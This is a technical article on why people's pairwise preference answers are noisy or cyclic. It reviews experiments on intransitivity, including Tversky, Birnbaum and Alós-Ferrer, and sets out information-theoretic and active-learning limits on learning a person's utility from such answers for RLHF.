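P(A chosen over B at time t) depends on uₜ(A) − uₜ(B)

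Keswani and colleagues describe three ways a person's answers to moral questions could change. People might ignore some features to save effort, consider more features, or change their values entirely. In each case, answers given close together in time would agree more than answers given far apart. Independent noise would not produce this pattern.

Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people's choices became more consistent even without feedback. The share of people whose choices fitted a ranking without ties rose from 34% in the first round of 15 menus to 57.5% in the fifth. The first and last rounds used the same order, so a change of order can't explain the improvement. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1.

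People may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have settled on a shortcut, as Spicer and colleagues' participants seemed to. Either way, learning can't fully explain the inconsistency, because more than 40% of Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants still didn't fit a strict ranking in the last round, and Agranov and Ortoleva's students kept switching late in their experiment.

### What the explanations imply for a learner

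Anyone designing an algorithm to turn these answers into a utility has to decide whether it should ask again, whether it should aim for an average utility, and whether it should record the variation.

| Explanation | Does repetition help? | Is average utility a sensible target? | What does variation reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response noise | Yes, errors average out | Yes, since the utility is fixed | How close the options are |
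| Preference noise | Yes, but it reveals a range of preferences | Only if one compromise suits the person | Which tradeoffs the person is unsure about |
| Lapses | Yes, but attention checks may be cheaper | Yes, after allowing for lapses | How attentive the person is |
| Indifference | Little, once the tie is clear | Yes, with equal utilities | That either option will do |
| Deliberate randomization | Only to learn the proportions | No, if the person values the mixture itself | The mixture the person wants |
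| Learning or simplification | Yes, but it may change the answers | No, it blends old and new preferences | When the preference changed |

Averaging works worst on preference noise, where the person's preferences themselves vary. Someone might want short chatbot replies on workdays and long ones at weekends. Averaging these preferences gives a medium-length reply, which she never wants. If the algorithm's input includes the day, it can learn both preferences from answers that would otherwise look like noise. If her preferences vary for no reason the algorithm can observe, a compromise may be the best it can do.

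Using the wrong model also causes errors that more data won't fix. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both kinds of noise and then fitted a model that allowed only for response noise. Risk-neutral people came out as risk-averse, and very risk-averse people came out as less risk-averse than they were. The same mistake can distort comparisons between people. In the choice between $5 and the gamble, someone who gambles 53% of the time can have a more cautious average α than someone who gambles 47% of the time, if the first person's preferences vary more. A developer who compared two groups of users this way could conclude that they want different things when they differ mainly in how much their preferences vary.

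## Whether cycles in choice are noise or real

If someone picks poem A over B, B over C, and C over A, no utilities can reproduce her answers. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers rates the three poems equal, because each won once and lost once, so it predicts that she will pick either poem in any pair with 50% probability. Even if she repeated the same three answers a hundred times, the fitted utilities would be the same as for someone who flips coins.

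If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, what an algorithm learns depends on which pairs it asks about. It will conclude that A is best if it asks only about A and B and about B and C, but that B is best if it asks only about B and C and about C and A. This is a serious problem if the cycle is real, meaning that it would remain after random errors had averaged out, but many cycles are produced by those errors.

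### Cycles from noise alone

Suppose a woman ranks three poems A, B, C, but finds them so close that she picks the one she ranks higher only 60% of the time in each pair. She will pick A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%. So 24% of her sets of three answers will be cycles, compared with 25% for coin flips. If she picks the higher-ranked poem with probability p in every pair, the share of cycles is p(1 − p), which is half the rate at which she switches her answer when asked about the same pair twice.

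| Picks the better option | Switching rate | Cycles among sets of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 80% | 32% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% |

Choosing between A and C is usually easier than choosing within the other two pairs, because the gap between A and C is larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time each will pick A over C 69% of the time, which lowers the share of cycles only to 22%.

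Some researchers have therefore looked for cycles that run in one direction more often than the other. This asymmetry isn't enough to show that the cycles are real either, since the woman in the example has transitive preferences and still produces one cycle 1.5 times as often as its opposite.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows that counting cycles is also a poor way to measure how inconsistent someone is. A person might rank 102 poems and answer every question by that ranking, except that she picks the bottom poem over the top one. That one answer creates 100 three-poem cycles. Reversing two poems that were two places apart would have created only one.

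### Tversky's five gambles

The best-known evidence for real cycles comes from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles, *a* to *e*. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to notice. Tversky expected some people to ignore that difference and choose the bigger prize when they compared neighboring gambles. But when they compared *a* with *e*, they would see that *e* was much more likely to win and choose it. They would therefore prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d*, *d* to *e*, and *e* to *a*.

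Tversky tested 18 students briefly and kept the eight whose answers leaned this way. These eight then chose from each of the ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles in between. He judged the results by weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time. People with fixed utilities satisfy this condition if their random errors are equally likely to favor either option. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students violated it.

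Statisticians have disagreed ever since about how many of Tversky's eight students violated transitivity. If someone is indifferent between three gambles, her majority choices will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however often she answers, so a test has to allow for cycles that arise by chance. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test and concluded that only one of the students violated transitivity significantly. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, applied more accurate methods and found that three did.

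A Bayesian analysis compared weak stochastic transitivity with a model that allows any pattern of choices, and found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students. Ranyard and colleagues report that the same kind of analysis found strong evidence against it for over 20% of participants in four later versions of the experiment. So majority cycles do seem to occur in some people, at least with these gambles. The eight students' results can't show how common these cycles are, because Tversky selected the students for their answers.

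### Rankings that change

A majority cycle can arise without cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic advisor who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always chooses the nearer of two meeting places. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on two days out of three. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but her preferences on any given day form a ranking with no cycle.

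This is a case of preference noise, and Regenwetter and colleagues describe it with a mixture model. Every answer follows some transitive ranking, but the ranking can change from one answer to the next. The model implies a different condition, called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. If her answers come from a mixture of rankings, both preferences hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, she also prefers A to C. If she chooses A over C only 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings can explain her answers, even though her majority choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The advisor's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly at the limit and therefore allowed.

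Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one triangle inequality, but most of them by so little that it could be due to chance. The violation was clearly significant for one student and borderline for another. Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own version with 18 students, whom they didn't select for their answers. They used updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches or movie rentals. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of answers significantly broke the inequalities, about as many as chance would produce.

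However, both of those sets came from the same student, and each result had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. That student probably did depart from the mixture model, but ordinary mistakes could still be the reason, because the model assumes that people never make any.

### Estimating the error rate

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but objected that choice percentages alone can't settle the question. Suppose a man makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds he picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 he makes the opposite choices. His answers form a cycle in every round, but his overall percentages are almost the same as the advisor's and satisfy the triangle inequality.

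The inequality can also fail for someone whose preferences have no cycles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a person who always prefers A to B to C, but answers wrongly 25% of the time on A against C and 5% of the time on the other two pairs. The case is somewhat artificial, since A against C is usually the easiest pair.

| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
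|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor whose ranking changes, never cyclic | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Satisfied |
| Man who is cyclic in every round | 66% | 66% | 34% | Violated | Satisfied |
| Person with a fixed ranking who makes mistakes | 95% | 95% | 75% | Satisfied | Violated |

To tell real cycles from noise, Birnbaum asks each question twice in the same round and treats any change of answer as an error. This assumes that the person's true preferences stay fixed within a round and that errors are independent. Someone with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate on each pair will produce a cycle by accident 9% of the time, but the same cycle twice in one round only 0.7% of the time. Someone with a real cycle and the same error rate will produce it twice in 53% of rounds.

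Birnbaum (2023) applied this method to 220 students in *Dominance and transitivity*. Each gamble paid out according to whether the student drew a red, white or blue marble:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y for two of the three colors, Y pays more than Z for two, and Z pays more than X for two. Anyone who picks the gamble that pays more on more colors will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Across four sets of gambles like this, about 9% of the students' sets of three answers were cycles. After correcting for errors, Birnbaum estimated that only about 3% were real. Students who gave a cycle the first time repeated it the second time in only 41 of 155 cases (26%), while they repeated the most common transitive pattern 71% of the time.

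A low average rate of cycles can hide a few people whose choices often form cycles. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), people answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 participants showed signs of real cycles for at least one set of gambles, at least some of the time. Only one of them seemed to follow the rule of picking whichever gamble wins on more colors.

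Researchers also disagree about whether repeated answers are independent, as the triangle inequality test assumes. Birnbaum found that for 15 of the 18 students in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, rounds that were further apart tended to agree less, as we would expect if preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object that the tests of independence he developed later have unknown error rates and give results that don't replicate within the same person. Researchers who want to avoid this dispute have to keep every answer in the order it was given, not just the totals. Nobody can run Birnbaum's analysis on Tversky's experiment, because only the totals survive.

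### A test based on response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to avoid assumptions about the shape of the noise by using response times. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Mistakes mostly happen when a preference is weak, so they tend to be slow. To test whether someone really prefers A to B, the researchers set a time limit *t* and count only the answers that came within it. If A is level or ahead at every possible limit, and strictly ahead at some, they conclude that the person prefers A on average. In symbols, the condition is

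P(A over B) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B over A) × F_B(t) for every t

where F_A(t) is the share of choices of A that took no longer than *t*, and F_B(t) is the same for B.

The test also works when preferences change from one answer to the next. Even if a person's utilities vary, the average differences around a loop, u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A), always add up to zero. If the test shows that all three averages are positive, changing utilities can't explain the result.

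One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 on 65% of occasions, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 on 90%. But the same participant chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 on 60% of occasions. All three preferences passed the test, so the researchers counted this as a real cycle. Another participant had a majority cycle with similar percentages (55%, 80% and 60%), but one of the three preferences failed the test, so that cycle may have been noise.

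The researchers applied the test to two existing datasets. In one, 60 people answered 20 pairs 48 times each, and in the other, 30 people answered ten pairs 20 times each while in a brain scanner. The researchers report that 19% of cycles in the larger dataset and 14% in the scanner dataset were real, but they count as a "cycle" any closed sequence of gambles, such as A–B–C–A, for which the test revealed a preference at every step, even if those preferences formed an ordinary ranking. The test revealed a preference at every step in only 21% of sequences in the larger dataset and 54% in the scanner dataset.

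| Average per person | Larger dataset | Scanner dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those sequences that were cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Share of majority cycles that the test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests the test confirmed cycles in roughly 4% of all sequences in the larger dataset and 7% in the scanner dataset. The other majority cycles could be real or noise.

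These percentages may make preferences look more disordered than they are, because the sets of three gambles overlap. Suppose someone ranks five gambles consistently, except that she picks the bottom one over the top one when comparing them directly. Only one of her ten pairwise preferences is out of line, but three of the ten possible sets of three become cyclic.

A bigger concern is that some cycles could be due to chance. The mathematical guarantee applies to a person's true choice probabilities and response times, which the researchers had to estimate from limited data. Suppose someone is indifferent between two gambles, and her speed is unrelated to her choice. If we sort twenty of her answers from fastest to slowest and keep a running count of her choices, there is about a 35% chance that one of the gambles never falls behind the other. The test could then report a preference that doesn't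 exist, and a few such errors could complete a cycle.

A later version of the paper (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adds a simpler check that makes luck a less likely explanation for the cycles in the scanner dataset. In 90% of that dataset's majority cycles, people answered every pair in the cycle faster than their own median time, which suggests that the choices weren't close. In the larger dataset, the figure was only 54%.

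In many of the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then undid all of these trades in one step by accepting a much worse chance for a much bigger prize. Other cycles ran in the opposite direction, as Tversky had predicted.

Together, these studies make it likely that some people's preferences contain real cycles. But the researchers designed or chose the gambles to provoke cycles, and most choices still fitted a ranking. Real cycles are probably rarer in ordinary choices.

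### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

We know very little about real cycles in human judgments of AI outputs. Most preference data can't reveal them, because annotators usually compare only two responses to each prompt. Scores and rankings can't either, because they always put responses in a consistent order. To find a real cycle, researchers would have to ask the same person to compare three responses in every possible pair, preferably several times.

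Anyone who looks for cycles in people's answers should expect many accidental ones. In the small retest of chatbot replies with and without stored memories, people did not pick the same side again 32% of the time. If three pairs of replies were all that noisy, about 16% of sets of three answers would form cycles even if everyone had a fixed ranking.

Real cycles are still plausible. A reader might compare three chatbot replies, each slightly shorter and slightly less accurate than the one before. She might ignore a small loss of accuracy and prefer the second reply to the first and the third to the second, but then prefer the first to the third because she notices the combined loss. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in choices between sound systems, flight plans and software packages, which also differ in several features.

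Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges are not evidence about people. An AI judge can produce a cycle just by favoring one position. If it always picks the first response and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Repeating the questions with the responses in the same order will give the same cycle. For the Llama model that compared product descriptions, position decided 72% of pairs, so such cycles could be common. Swapping the responses in each pair exposes these cycles, because the judge then picks the other response.

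Pooling answers from different people can also create cycles. If one annotator ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called the Condorcet paradox. Three people who rank the poems at random will produce a majority cycle about 6% of the time, and a very large group will do so about 9% of the time. RLHF datasets usually combine answers from many people, so a cycle in the totals doesn't show that any individual has cyclic preferences.

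### What to aim for when cycles are real

If someone's preferences contain a real cycle, there may be no best response for an algorithm to find. One possible target is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response more than half the time. It can exist even when other responses form a cycle. If poem D beats A, B and C, a developer looking for the best poem can ignore a cycle among A, B and C.

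The main drawback is that a Condorcet winner may not exist. Tversky's predicted pattern has none, because every gamble loses to at least one other. Even when one exists, confirming it means comparing it with every alternative, often many times. This is impossible when the alternatives are the billions of different responses a chatbot could write.

Another target is a mixed policy, which picks responses at random with fixed probabilities. Game theory guarantees that, for any finite set of responses, some mixture wins at least half the time on average against every alternative. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards a policy like this. It uses a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, instead of a reward model that scores one response at a time.

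Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley-Terry model will rank A highest because A wins the most comparisons overall. But someone who always gets A would prefer C 70% of the time. The mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time uses A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven. It includes C most often because C's only loss is narrow.

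Using C every time would be simpler. At worst, C is compared with B, which the person prefers 60% of the time. The mixture lowers that worst case to 50%, but it makes the responses unpredictable, and each of them still loses to some other response. Adeney's experiment with lottery mixtures also suggests that people rarely value a mixture for its own sake.

Predicting a preference for each pair of responses also takes more data than estimating a utility for each response. Sixteen responses have only 16 utilities, but they form 120 pairs. A neural network can generalize from one pair to another, but a model flexible enough to represent real cycles can also learn accidental ones. Suppose an algorithm sees an accidental cycle in the answers of the woman who ranks the poems A, B, C and picks the better one 60% of the time. If it then gives her each poem a third of the time, about 57% of the time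 she will prefer A to the poem she gets, so it would have been better to always give her A.

A mixture is also a poor solution if the cycle comes from pooling different people's answers. Each of the three annotators in the Condorcet example would get their favorite poem only a third of the time and their least favorite just as often. A separate model for each annotator could give them their favorite every time.

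## How much a series of noisy answers can teach

A person's preferences are easiest to learn when the person has one fixed utility, no cycles in their preferences, and makes only occasional random mistakes. Even then, there are mathematical limits on what an algorithm can learn from a given number of answers. These limits get tighter as the assumptions about mistakes become more realistic.

Suppose a woman judges kidney patients by how many days of life they would gain and how long they have waited. For her, some number of extra days of life makes up for having waited one year less. An algorithm must find this number, given only that it is a whole number from 1 to 1,024, so there are 1,024 candidate utilities.

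If she never made a mistake, ten questions would be enough. In the first, she chooses between patient A, who would gain 512 more days, and patient B, who has waited a year longer. If she picks A, her number is 512 or less. Each question halves the remaining candidates, so ten questions reduce 1,024 candidates to one. Nine questions can't be enough, because nine two-option answers form only 512 different patterns.

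### Information in one answer

Now suppose she answers wrongly with probability e, independently each time, however easy or hard the question is. A perfect answer to a question that halves the candidates provides one bit of information. With errors, the most an answer can provide is

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If she gives 1,000 answers with an error rate of 10%, listing which ones are wrong would take about 469 bits. The answers contain at most 1,000 bits, so at most 531 bits, or 0.53 per answer, can be about her utility. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats this kind of search as sending a message through a noisy channel, where the message is the identity of the right candidate. In our example, the message is ten bits long, so the minimum number of answers is ten divided by the information per answer.

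| Error rate | Most information per answer | Answers needed for 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

The limit applies to every algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power. A developer can still reduce the number of answers needed by starting with fewer candidates. If data from other people had already narrowed the range to 64 numbers, the message would be six bits long, and the minimum at a 20% error rate would fall from 36 answers to 22.

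Poorly chosen questions provide much less information than the maximum. At a 10% error rate, a question can provide up to 0.53 bits, but it provides only 0.21 bits if 90% of the candidates predict the same answer.

In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people departed from their majority answer about 14% of the time on the closest kidney pair. If those departures are errors, each answer from someone with that error rate provides at most 0.42 bits. But a single error rate for all questions is unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) criticizes standard noisy-label methods for making a similar assumption, since ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement than clear ones.

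Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the utility gap between the two options. When the gap is small, the information an answer gives about which option is better shrinks with the square of the gap. An answer provides up to 0.16 bits when the gap is 1, 0.04 when it is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.25. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) uses the same relationship to prove a lower bound for algorithms that search for the best option by comparing pairs.

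This is consistent with the earlier result that comparisons near 50% carry the most information about the size of the gap. If someone picks poem A 50 times out of 100, we know that the gap is small, but not which poem they prefer.

### The cost of repeating a question

The obvious way to deal with random mistakes is to ask again and take the majority answer. Suppose a person picks the option she prefers with probability p each time. After k answers, the expected number of votes for that option exceeds half by k(p − ½), while the random variation has a standard deviation of √(kp(1 − p)). The lead grows faster than the variation, so the majority is eventually right. For 95% confidence, the lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

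k ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The number of repeats therefore grows roughly as 1/(p − ½)². The formula gives slightly low values for small k, so the first two figures below were calculated exactly.

| Chance of picking the preferred option | Answers for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 60% | About 65 |
| 55% | About 270 |
| 51% | About 6,800 |

Stopping as soon as one option is far enough ahead saves some of these answers. Gu and Xu (2023) analyze this rule in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. For 95% confidence when p is 0.8, the rule requires a lead of three votes and takes at most 5 answers on average, instead of 7. When p is 0.6, it requires a lead of eight votes and takes at most 40 answers on average, instead of 65. Using the rule requires knowing p or a lower bound on it.

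Repeating every question is still a wasteful way to learn a utility. For a 95% chance that all ten majority answers in the kidney search are right, each can be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. At a 20% error rate, that means asking each question 15 times, for 150 answers in total. Gu and Xu's formula for the best possible search suggests that about 41 would be enough, although it is exact only for very large numbers of candidates. About 34 of those are for finding the right number and 7 for confirming it. A good search can move on before settling a question, because later answers also provide evidence about it.

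Ranking a list involves the same two steps. With a 10% error rate, ranking a long list of poems takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons as it would with perfect answers. Finding roughly the right order accounts for 1.9 of that 2.3, and checking each poem against its neighbors accounts for the other 0.4.

### Errors that come back

Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. A persistent error is a wrong answer that a person gives again when the question is repeated, perhaps because she remembers her earlier answer or misreads the same sentence. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which comparing the same pair always gives the same result. A person who answered this way would have a switching rate of 0%, however many of her answers were wrong.

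If 8% of a person's answers are persistent errors and another 12% are independent errors, repeating the same questions without limit will reduce the error rate from 20% to 8%. Only answers about other pairs can correct the persistent errors.

Suppose a woman's true ranking of four poems is A, C, D, B, but she always picks B over A by mistake. She also picks A over C and D, and C and D over B. The true ranking contradicts only one of her answers. Any ranking that puts B above A contradicts at least two, so the algorithm can identify the mistake. If C were the only poem between A and B, three different rankings would each contradict one answer, and the algorithm couldn't identify the mistake.

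Neighboring poems in the ranking are even harder to order. If no poem comes between A and B, every other poem is either better than both or worse than both. Correct answers about the other poems would be the same whether A or B was ahead, so only the single answer comparing A and B helps order them. With 100 poems and a 10% error rate, we should expect wrong answers for about ten of the 99 neighboring pairs. An algorithm couldn't correct any one of these answers even if it had the correct positions of the other 98 poems.

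Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, prove that wrong answers mostly move items only a short distance from their true positions in a ranking. They assume that each pair has one fixed answer, that errors on different pairs are independent, and that each answer is right with a probability above one half by some fixed amount. The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is then very likely to be close to the true one. As the number of items, n, grows, their average displacement stays below a constant, and the largest displacement grows only with log n. An algorithm can find such a ranking with a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, far fewer than the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

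This is encouraging for long lists but is of little use for short ones. For 100 poems and a 10% error rate, the proof guarantees only that the average displacement is below about 51 places, while shuffling the poems at random would displace them by about 33. Real rankings should be much more accurate than the guarantee, but the proof doesn't establish by how much.

The most important assumption in practice is that errors on different pairs are independent. The annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" breaks it, because her errors all favor the more informative reply. Her answers may perfectly rank the replies by how informative they are, and comparing more pairs will only confirm that ranking. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs can be adapted to errors that aren't independent, as long as each answer is still more likely right than wrong given all the others. A misunderstanding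 shared across answers breaks even this weaker condition.

### When answers get noisier near the threshold

Active query selection is most attractive when it offers an exponential saving, where each additional answer reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. With perfect answers, ten chosen questions find the woman's number among 1,024, and eleven would find it among 2,048. Random questions don't achieve this saving, because most fall far from her number and the algorithm could already predict their answers.

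A constant error rate doesn't remove this saving. At a 20% error rate, the kidney search needs 36 answers instead of ten, but doubling the number of candidates still adds only about four. Errors are a more serious problem when their rate rises towards 50% near the threshold, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model and in people's answers to close questions.

Suppose the woman's true number is 300 days, and her chance of picking patient A at x extra days is 1 / (1 + e^−((x − 300)/50)). At 512 days she picks A 98.6% of the time, so her answer to the first question is almost always correct. At 310 days she picks A 55% of the time, and settling the question by repetition would take about 270 answers. At 301 days she picks A 50.5% of the time, and settling the question would take about 27,000 answers.

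An algorithm that uses the shape of this curve can do better than one that repeats each question until the answer is settled. If it asks every question close to the threshold, then after n answers the standard error of its estimate is about 100/√n days, which is ten days for 100 answers and one day for 10,000. The exponential saving is lost because each tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many answers.

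Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, work out how the saving depends on the shape of the curve near the threshold. They describe it by a number κ (kappa):

|P(A chosen at x) − ½| is proportional to |x − threshold|^(κ − 1)

If κ is 1, the probability jumps across 50% at the threshold, for example from 20% to 80%. If κ is 2, it crosses in a straight line, as the Bradley-Terry curve nearly does close to its middle. If κ is higher, the curve is flat around 50%. Castro and Nowak measure error by excess risk, which is how much more often a model mispredicts answers than the best possible model would. The table uses their formulas to show the number of answers needed to reduce the excess risk to a tenth.

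| Answers near the threshold | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jump across 50% (κ = 1) | A fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| Cross 50% in a straight line (κ = 2) | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| Flatten out briefly at 50% (κ = 3) | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Very flat around 50% (large κ) | About 100 times as many | About 100 times as many |

The formulas give the best guarantee an algorithm can offer if it knows κ but not the exact curve. A woman who gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of the question, would be in the first row. The kidney and lottery studies found far more switching on close pairs, which fits the second row better. Someone who has no preference between 250 and 350 days would be in the last row, since she has no exact threshold to find.

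Random questions compare better with chosen ones when the algorithm assumes a particular curve, provided the assumption is right. In the kidney example, random questions spread evenly from 1 to 1,024 days then require about five times as many answers as questions at the threshold, whatever the target precision. The factor depends on how much of the range is noisy. It would be about ten if her answers changed from mostly B to mostly A twice as sharply.

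Missing the exact threshold may matter little. If the estimate is ten days off, the algorithm mispredicts which patient she will usually pick only for pairs where she picks each patient about half the time. Averaged over the whole range, this raises its rate of wrong predictions by about 0.05 percentage points. The exact threshold matters more if the algorithm must get every pair right. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) sets this goal for RLHF comparisons, and has to assume that no pair is exactly tied. In its analysis, the number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the utility gap, so a few close pairs can account for most of the answers a dataset requires.

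Kääriäinen (2006) proves a more pessimistic result in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*. It doesn't assume any particular curve, and it allows the answers to a question that comes up often to be split 50 + ε to 50 − ε. Finding the more common answer then takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², and asking other questions instead can't avoid this. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain that Kääriäinen also proved a similar limit for people who never make mistakes, if the algorithm's model of them is wrong.

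For example, suppose a woman follows a complicated but perfectly consistent rule for choosing patients. The algorithm considers only two simple rules: pick whoever would gain more life, or pick whoever has waited longer. When these rules disagree, the first matches her choice 51% of the time and the second 49%. Her answers look to the algorithm like flips of a slightly biased coin, and it needs about 6,800 of them to identify the better rule with 95% confidence. Neither rule accounts for her departures from it, so the algorithm has no good way to choose more informative pairs.

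Kääriäinen concluded that researchers shouldn't expect exponential savings in realistic settings, but smaller savings remain possible. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* shows that chosen questions eventually need fewer answers than random ones under a standard model of noise near the threshold. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that chosen questions have an advantage even without assumptions about the noise. Choosing questions multiplies the main term in the number of answers needed by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available model. If that model mispredicts 10% of answers, chosen questions might need about a tenth as many answers as random ones, up to a constant factor. The advantage shrinks as the best model's error rate rises, and the proof applies at high precision, so it doesn't guarantee a saving with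 50 questions.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the exponential saving by letting the algorithm abstain from some predictions. They count each abstention as 0.49 of an error, just under the 0.5 expected from guessing. For a single threshold like the woman's, the number of answers then grows only with the square of the logarithm of the desired precision. In the kidney example, the algorithm could predict her choices at 200 and 400 days but abstain around 300. This would suit a system that can refer close cases to a person, but not one that has to choose a patient itself.

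### The ceiling on measured accuracy

If developers know how often people agree with themselves, they can calculate a range for the best accuracy a model can reach when tested against one new answer per question. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people agreed with themselves 80.7% of the time, which puts the best accuracy between 80.7% and 89.2%.

To derive both ends, let p be the chance that a person gives her majority answer to a question, and let m = 2p − 1. A coin flip has an m of 0, and an answer that never changes has an m of 1. If her answers are independent, then for that question

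chance that two answers agree = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + m²) / 2

best possible accuracy = p = (1 + m) / 2

Agreement of 80.7% means that m² averages 0.614 across people and questions. Since m is between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than m², so its average is at least 0.614 and the accuracy is at least (1 + 0.614) / 2 = 80.7%. The average of m also can't exceed 0.784, the square root of the average of m², so the accuracy is at most (1 + 0.784) / 2 = 89.2%.

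As in the retest of chatbot replies, the lower end applies if people are completely consistent on some questions and flip a coin on the rest, and the upper end applies if they are equally consistent on every question. The ceiling can't be below 80.7%, because a model that copied each person's answers from the first occasion would match their answers on the second 80.7% of the time.

The range assumes a separate prediction for each person. A single model for everyone has a lower ceiling whenever people differ in the answer they give most often. If some people repeated their first answer only because they remembered it, the ceiling would also be lower for questions they haven't seen before.

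None of this limits how accurately a model can predict majority preferences, because some of its apparent errors are test answers that depart from the majority. If people give their majority answer 89.2% of the time on every question, a model that scores 80% is right about the majority answer on about 88% of questions, since

0.88 × 0.892 + 0.12 × 0.108 ≈ 0.80

Noise in the training answers doesn't impose the ceiling either. If seven independent answers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, and a model can combine evidence from different questions in a similar way. This only works if the errors average out.

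### Bias from a wrong noise model

If an algorithm assumes the wrong model of the noise in a person's answers, its estimate of their utility can be biased no matter how many answers it collects, as in Bhatia and Loomes' simulations. This can happen even when the person's utility is fixed.

Suppose a man values a year of extra life and a year of waiting equally, at one unit of utility each. He chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, except that he answers at random 10% of the time. The algorithm doesn't allow for these lapses. It asks him two kinds of question many thousands of times:

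- When one patient would gain eight more years and the two are otherwise identical, he picks that patient 95.0% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a utility difference of 2.94, or 0.37 per year of life.
- When one patient has waited one year longer and the two are otherwise identical, he picks that patient 70.8% of the time. This converts to a difference of 0.89, or 0.89 per year of waiting.

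The algorithm estimates that a year of waiting matters 2.4 times as much to him as a year of life, although he values them equally. Lapses barely change the second percentage but cap the first, so a large gap in life expectancy looks much smaller than it is.

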